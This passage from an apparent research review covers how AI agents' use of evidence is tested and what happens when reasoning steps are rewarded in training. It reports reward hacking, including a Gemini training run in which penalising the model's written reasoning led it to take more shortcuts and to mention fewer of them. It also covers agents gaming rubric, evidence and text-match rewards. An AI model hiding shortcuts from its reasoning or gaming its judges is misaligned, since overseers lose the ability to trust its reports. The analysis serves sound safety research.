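The 18 questions make up 9% of the benchmark and come from 13 studies, so the uncertainty is large. The 95% interval for the share of reversals Opus followed runs from 39% to 80%. Questions that a single statistic can decide are also likely to be simpler than most in data analysis. Six of the 18 ask for well-known marker genes, and the Claude models answered 96% of those without any data. The 41% therefore does not estimate how often agents use the evidence in scientific work generally.

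Agents can rely less on memory when the data are synthetic. Zhang and Li used four synthetic genetics problems for which they knew how an edit should change the answer. In one, Opus estimated the difference between patients and controls as 1.87 on the original data and −1.87 after the researchers swapped the two groups. The true values were 2.40 and −2.40, so both estimates were wrong, but the estimate changed as it should have. Across the four problems, the Claude models' answers changed correctly in 53% of runs. Two runs on identical data agreed only 47% of the time, so the models' main difficulty here was imprecise analysis rather than a failure to follow the data.

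### Testing whether reasoning adapts

Zhang and Li start each run from scratch and compare the final answers. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency*, propose also changing the evidence partway through a run to test whether an agent revises the right part of its thinking. They call this within-task adaptivity.

One of their examples comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. The agent must move an object by controlling two endpoints. It believes that the white endpoint can move and that the dark-gray one is fixed. The evaluator copies the run at this point and gives each copy different evidence:

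| Evidence | What happens | Proper response |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory | A click on the dark-gray endpoint makes the two swap roles | Give up the idea that the dark-gray one can't move |
| Confirming | The white endpoint jumps to a black cell that the agent clicks | Keep the belief that the white endpoint can move |
| Irrelevant | Clicking an obstacle moves neither endpoint | Keep both beliefs |
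| None | Nothing new | Continue as before |

Because the copies share the same history, earlier chance differences can't explain why they diverge. The confirming and irrelevant branches also make it possible to identify an agent that changes its mind whatever the evidence. Kim and Kim want evaluators to record the agent's hypothesis or plan before and after the new evidence, and to give every branch the same budget. Otherwise, an agent that keeps clicking until something works could look like one that has learned from its mistake.

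They also propose testing across-task adaptivity, an agent's ability to apply what it has learned to related problems. If coloured pixels fall to the bottom of a grid in one puzzle, adding a grey background shouldn't affect how the agent solves it. If connected pixels must fall as a single object, the agent should change its method.

Kim and Kim propose a framework with worked examples but don't use it to compare models. Puzzles with unfamiliar rules are a good place to start because the agent has little background knowledge to weigh against what it observes. In other fields, the evaluator would have to decide whether the new evidence is strong enough that the agent should change its mind.

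### The cost compared with annotation

Testing an agent on edited data takes more runs than scoring it once, but those runs can be short. In Zhang and Li's study, the median Claude run took 30 seconds on the original data, 49 on withdrawn data and 38 on reversed data. The whole study used 2,944 runs. Preparation is harder to scale up, because the researchers built and verified every edit by hand and could do so only for questions with a suitable statistic.

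An evaluator can annotate a trace from almost any task without editing the evidence, but needs new labels whenever an agent produces new traces. Open-Endedness Bench, for instance, needs hundreds of calls to a judge for each run. By contrast, evaluators can reuse Zhang and Li's edited files for every later agent.

Automation can make the edits cheaper. Karvonen and colleagues built a system in which a language model finds unexpected behaviour and edits the prompt to investigate the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After the system renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in 1 of 30. A thorough investigation involves roughly 10 to 15 such experiments and costs about $1.90 in calls to the investigating model, excluding calls to the model under study.

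An experiment like this can show that an edit changed a model's behaviour, but not whether the model was right to change. To judge that, the evaluator has to know what the edited evidence supports, which is why Zhang and Li need a statistic for every question. Rousseau and colleagues avoid editing by hand, but they rely on a language model to write pages that are true or false as instructed. When three annotators checked a sample of 50 pages, their judgments matched the intended label for factual accuracy 85.5% of the time.

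Evaluators can compare a model's answers across versions of the evidence without seeing its written reasoning. As long as they control the evidence the model receives, they can therefore use these tests on a closed model whose developer withholds its reasoning.

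## What happens when reasoning steps are rewarded in training

Developers can use a trace score as a training reward as well as a measurement. Rewarding only right answers does not discourage lucky or careless reasoning, so developers may want to reward good steps too. But the model may then learn to write whatever scores well, which would make the score a poor guide to its reasoning.

### Rewarding answers and rewarding steps

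*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a task in ordinary language. Outcome-based feedback concerns only the final answer, while process-based feedback concerns each step. The researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and human annotators then looked for mistakes in the reasoning behind its correct answers.

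In each round of training, the model wrote many attempts at each problem, then learned to imitate the best ones. In one version, the best attempts were those with the right answer. In others, a reward model (a second language model that scores solutions) chose them. One reward model had learned to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be right. Another had learned from human labels to judge whether the steps so far were correct.

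| How the model learned | Wrong answers | Flawed reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating attempts with right answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Reward model trained on answers | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human-written solutions, then reward model trained on answers | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human-written solutions, then reward model trained on steps | 12.9% | 3.8% |

In every row, a reward model also picked the final solution from 96 attempts. The difference between the last two rows is negligible, because annotators often disagreed. The 3.8% would be 0.5% if both annotators had to find a mistake and 7.1% if one was enough.

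Surprisingly, the reward model trained only on answers did about as well as the one trained on steps. Its predictions even agreed more with the human step labels than with the answer labels it was trained on. This is probably because a wrong step in school arithmetic usually leads to a wrong answer, so checking the steps is a good way to predict the answer. Uesato and colleagues warn that the effect may be specific to this dataset. On multiple-choice questions, a reward model trained on answers might learn to approve bad arguments, because they often lead to the right option.

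In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues also studied reward models that score every step. DeepSeek-AI later avoided neural reward models for R1-Zero because of reward hacking.

### Rubrics against miracle steps

Mang and colleagues tried to use training to reduce miracle steps, which are unexplained jumps to the right expression. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a ten-point rubric for each training problem. A rubric might require a check that a denominator isn't zero or an explanation of how one step leads to the next, but it was supposed to accept any valid method. Gemini marked sample solutions against these rubrics, and the researchers trained a reward model with 4 billion parameters to reproduce the marks. They then trained one small model with this reward and another with a reward for right answers only.

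The rubric reward improved both accuracy and the judged quality of the reasoning. On AIME 2024, the model trained with the answer reward solved 57.9% of problems at least once in 1,024 attempts, and the model trained with the rubric reward solved 83.9%. Gemini graded at least one correct solution as sound for 26.7% of problems with the answer reward and 62.6% with the rubric reward.

One problem shows the kind of change Mang and colleagues wanted. A point is reflected in the x-axis, moved up two units and reflected in the y-axis. After six rounds of this it is at (−7, −1), and the solver must find where it started. The model trained on answers counted each movement as a full round, so it undid only two rounds instead of six. It still got the right answer, because two rounds return the point to where it was. The model trained on rubrics worked out that two rounds cancel, so six must as well,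 but then made a harmless slip while checking its answer. Such errors rose from 67 to 118 with rubric training, which they attribute to longer and more detailed working.

Gemini isn't an independent judge of this reward, since it wrote the rubrics and supplied the marks. However, human annotators also checked a sample of correct answers, drawn from four attempts per question by each model:

| Reward | Correct answers | Sound, according to people | Unsound |
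|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 403 | 251 | 38% |
| Rubric | 457 | 304 | 33% |

The rubric reward produced more sound solutions, but mostly because the model got more answers right. The fall in the unsound share is small and could be due to chance. The training doesn't seem to have taught the model to hide its flaws from Gemini, which caught 152 of the 153 unsound solutions from the model trained on rubrics, compared with 144 of 152 from the other model.

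Mang and colleagues also report that miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50. This figure is less reliable because the count leaves out solutions to which Gemini gave full rubric marks. They exclude these on the reasoning that a rubric reward can't fix a flaw the rubric doesn't detect. But training pushes the model towards full marks, so the count would also fall if solutions came to satisfy the rubric while still containing miracle steps.

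### Rewarding search agents for using their evidence

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, applied the idea to search agents. Their method, VERITAS, starts from the training used for Search-R1 and adds two small rewards to the usual one for an answer that matches the key:

$$R = R_{\text{match}} + 0.05\,R_{\text{evidence}} + 0.02\,R_{\text{answer}}$$

The evidence reward is given for reasoning that takes account of the pages the agent has just retrieved, as judged by a 14-billion-parameter reward model trained on labels from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It is meant to discourage failures like one in a Search-R1 trace, where the agent retrieved a page naming a banker's parents as Samuel Sachs and Louisa Goldman, then wrote that there was no information about Louisa Goldman's husband. For the answer reward, a program simply checks whether the text of the final answer appears in the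 last piece of reasoning.

These are the averages across seven question-answering datasets:

| Training | Exact match | Reasoning uses the evidence | Answer appears in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.1% | 61% | 81% |
| Search-R1 with a format reward | 43.6% | 36% | 15% |
| VERITAS, evidence reward only | 44.7% | 70% | 87% |
| VERITAS, both rewards | 44.5% | 69% | 87% |

Accuracy and process scores both rose with VERITAS, though accuracy rose by less than two points. The evidence score is hard to interpret because the same reward model supplied it in training and evaluation. Xu and colleagues say they avoided this circularity by using a different judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it scored only existing agents, not those trained with VERITAS.

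The agent trained with only the evidence reward also improved on one measure that the reward didn't target, becoming more likely to state its answer in its reasoning. That is modest support, since an agent can state an answer without having drawn it from the evidence.

The timing of the reward also mattered. VERITAS normally rewards only right answers during the first pass through the training data, then phases in the other rewards. When Xu and colleagues gave the evidence reward from the start, the evidence score reached 77%, but exact match was only 43.3%. They call this reward hacking. The agent may instead have really used its evidence more but explored fewer ways of searching, as their training curves suggest. An independent judge could help separate the two explanations.

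The format reward had almost the opposite effect, with accuracy rising slightly while both process scores fell sharply. After retrieving some pages, the agent often wrote only what it needed to find next, without discussing what it had found. Evidently, an agent's answers can improve slightly while its trace becomes much less useful.

### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives the details. The run was small and wasn't part of any production model.

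During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning. But signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests the pressure on the reasoning caused the change.

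Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and that the signs in its solutions tracked the true number. The figures would then work out as follows:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

On these assumptions, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while the number of mentioned ones fell by only about 10%. The model still mentioned most of its shortcuts, but used fewer of the telltale words. The problem had grown, but anyone tracking only those words would have thought it had more than halved.

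It is easy to see how such a penalty could go wrong. Imagine a hard problem on which honest attempts succeed 20% of the time and shortcuts 80%. A right answer earns 1 point, and mentioning a shortcut costs 0.7:

| Approach | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.2 |
| Shortcut, mentioned | 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 0.8 |

The penalty makes an honest attempt score higher than one that openly takes the shortcut, as the developer intended, but an attempt that takes the shortcut without mentioning it in the reasoning scores highest. The model doesn't need to plan any deception. If some of its attempts happen to leave the shortcut out of the reasoning, training makes them more common because they score higher.

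Dragan and Popa cite the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The same problem could affect a reward for good reasoning, because a model that loses points for visible faults can score higher by making them less visible. How easily it does so may depend on how well it can control its written reasoning, an ability that varies between models. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than all other current models on CoTControl, a benchmark of this ability.

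### Why a judge needs checking again after training

Google's result shows why researchers can't assume that a judge will stay accurate after a model has trained against it. But it doesn't show that every process reward fails. Human annotators found fewer reasoning errors in Uesato and colleagues' models, and they found that more of the solutions from the model trained on rubrics were sound.

Suppose a judge catches 80 of the 100 faults in a set of traces. Training then makes 60 of those 80 disappear from the judge's list. The model has learned to avoid 30 of them, but it has only reworded the other 30 so that the judge misses them:

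| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Faults | 100 | 70 |
| Faults the judge catches | 80 | 20 |
| Share caught | 80% | 29% |

The reasoning contains 30% fewer faults after training, but the judge finds 75% fewer. The judge's accuracy before training therefore can't be used to estimate its accuracy afterward.

Researchers therefore need to compare the judge with people again, using traces from the newly trained model. Mang and colleagues did this for Gemini, though they accept that their fixed reward model could become less accurate as the model it scores improves. Xu and colleagues checked their reward model on 100 examples from Search-R1, so their check can't show whether the agent learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes during VERITAS training.

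SeekBench's Reasoning Quality Index would be particularly easy to game, since an agent can raise it by quoting a page in every step or by not writing down its plans.

### Rewards that depend on more than the wording

A reward is harder to game when it depends on something the model can't write itself. Suppose the opera agent earns a point if a judge finds its reasoning careful and well supported. It might learn to write "I have checked this against a reliable biography" whether or not it has. If it instead earns a point for citing a passage that supports its claim, a program can check that the quoted words appear on a page the search tool returned, which the agent can't change.

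A reward can be unreliable even if a program can check it. VERITAS's answer reward uses a simple text match, but the agent writes both texts that the program compares. The agent can earn the reward by writing "Latvia" in its reasoning before it answers "Latvia", even if it found no evidence. A citation reward is better because one of the two texts comes from outside the agent.

Citation rewards would still have weaknesses. A program can confirm that a quotation is exact, but deciding whether the passage supports the claim often takes a judge that the agent could learn to fool. If every supported citation earned a point, an agent could score well by citing many trivial facts. It could also answer from memory that Maren was Latvian and then search for a page to cite, without learning to base its answer on evidence.

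To teach that directly, a developer could sometimes change the biography during training and reward the agent for answering "Estonia" when the page gives Tartu. This reward would depend only on the final answer, so the agent couldn't earn it by writing more persuasive reasoning. But the agent might learn to believe any page it was given, so the developer would also need examples in which the altered page was clearly unreliable and the agent should doubt it.
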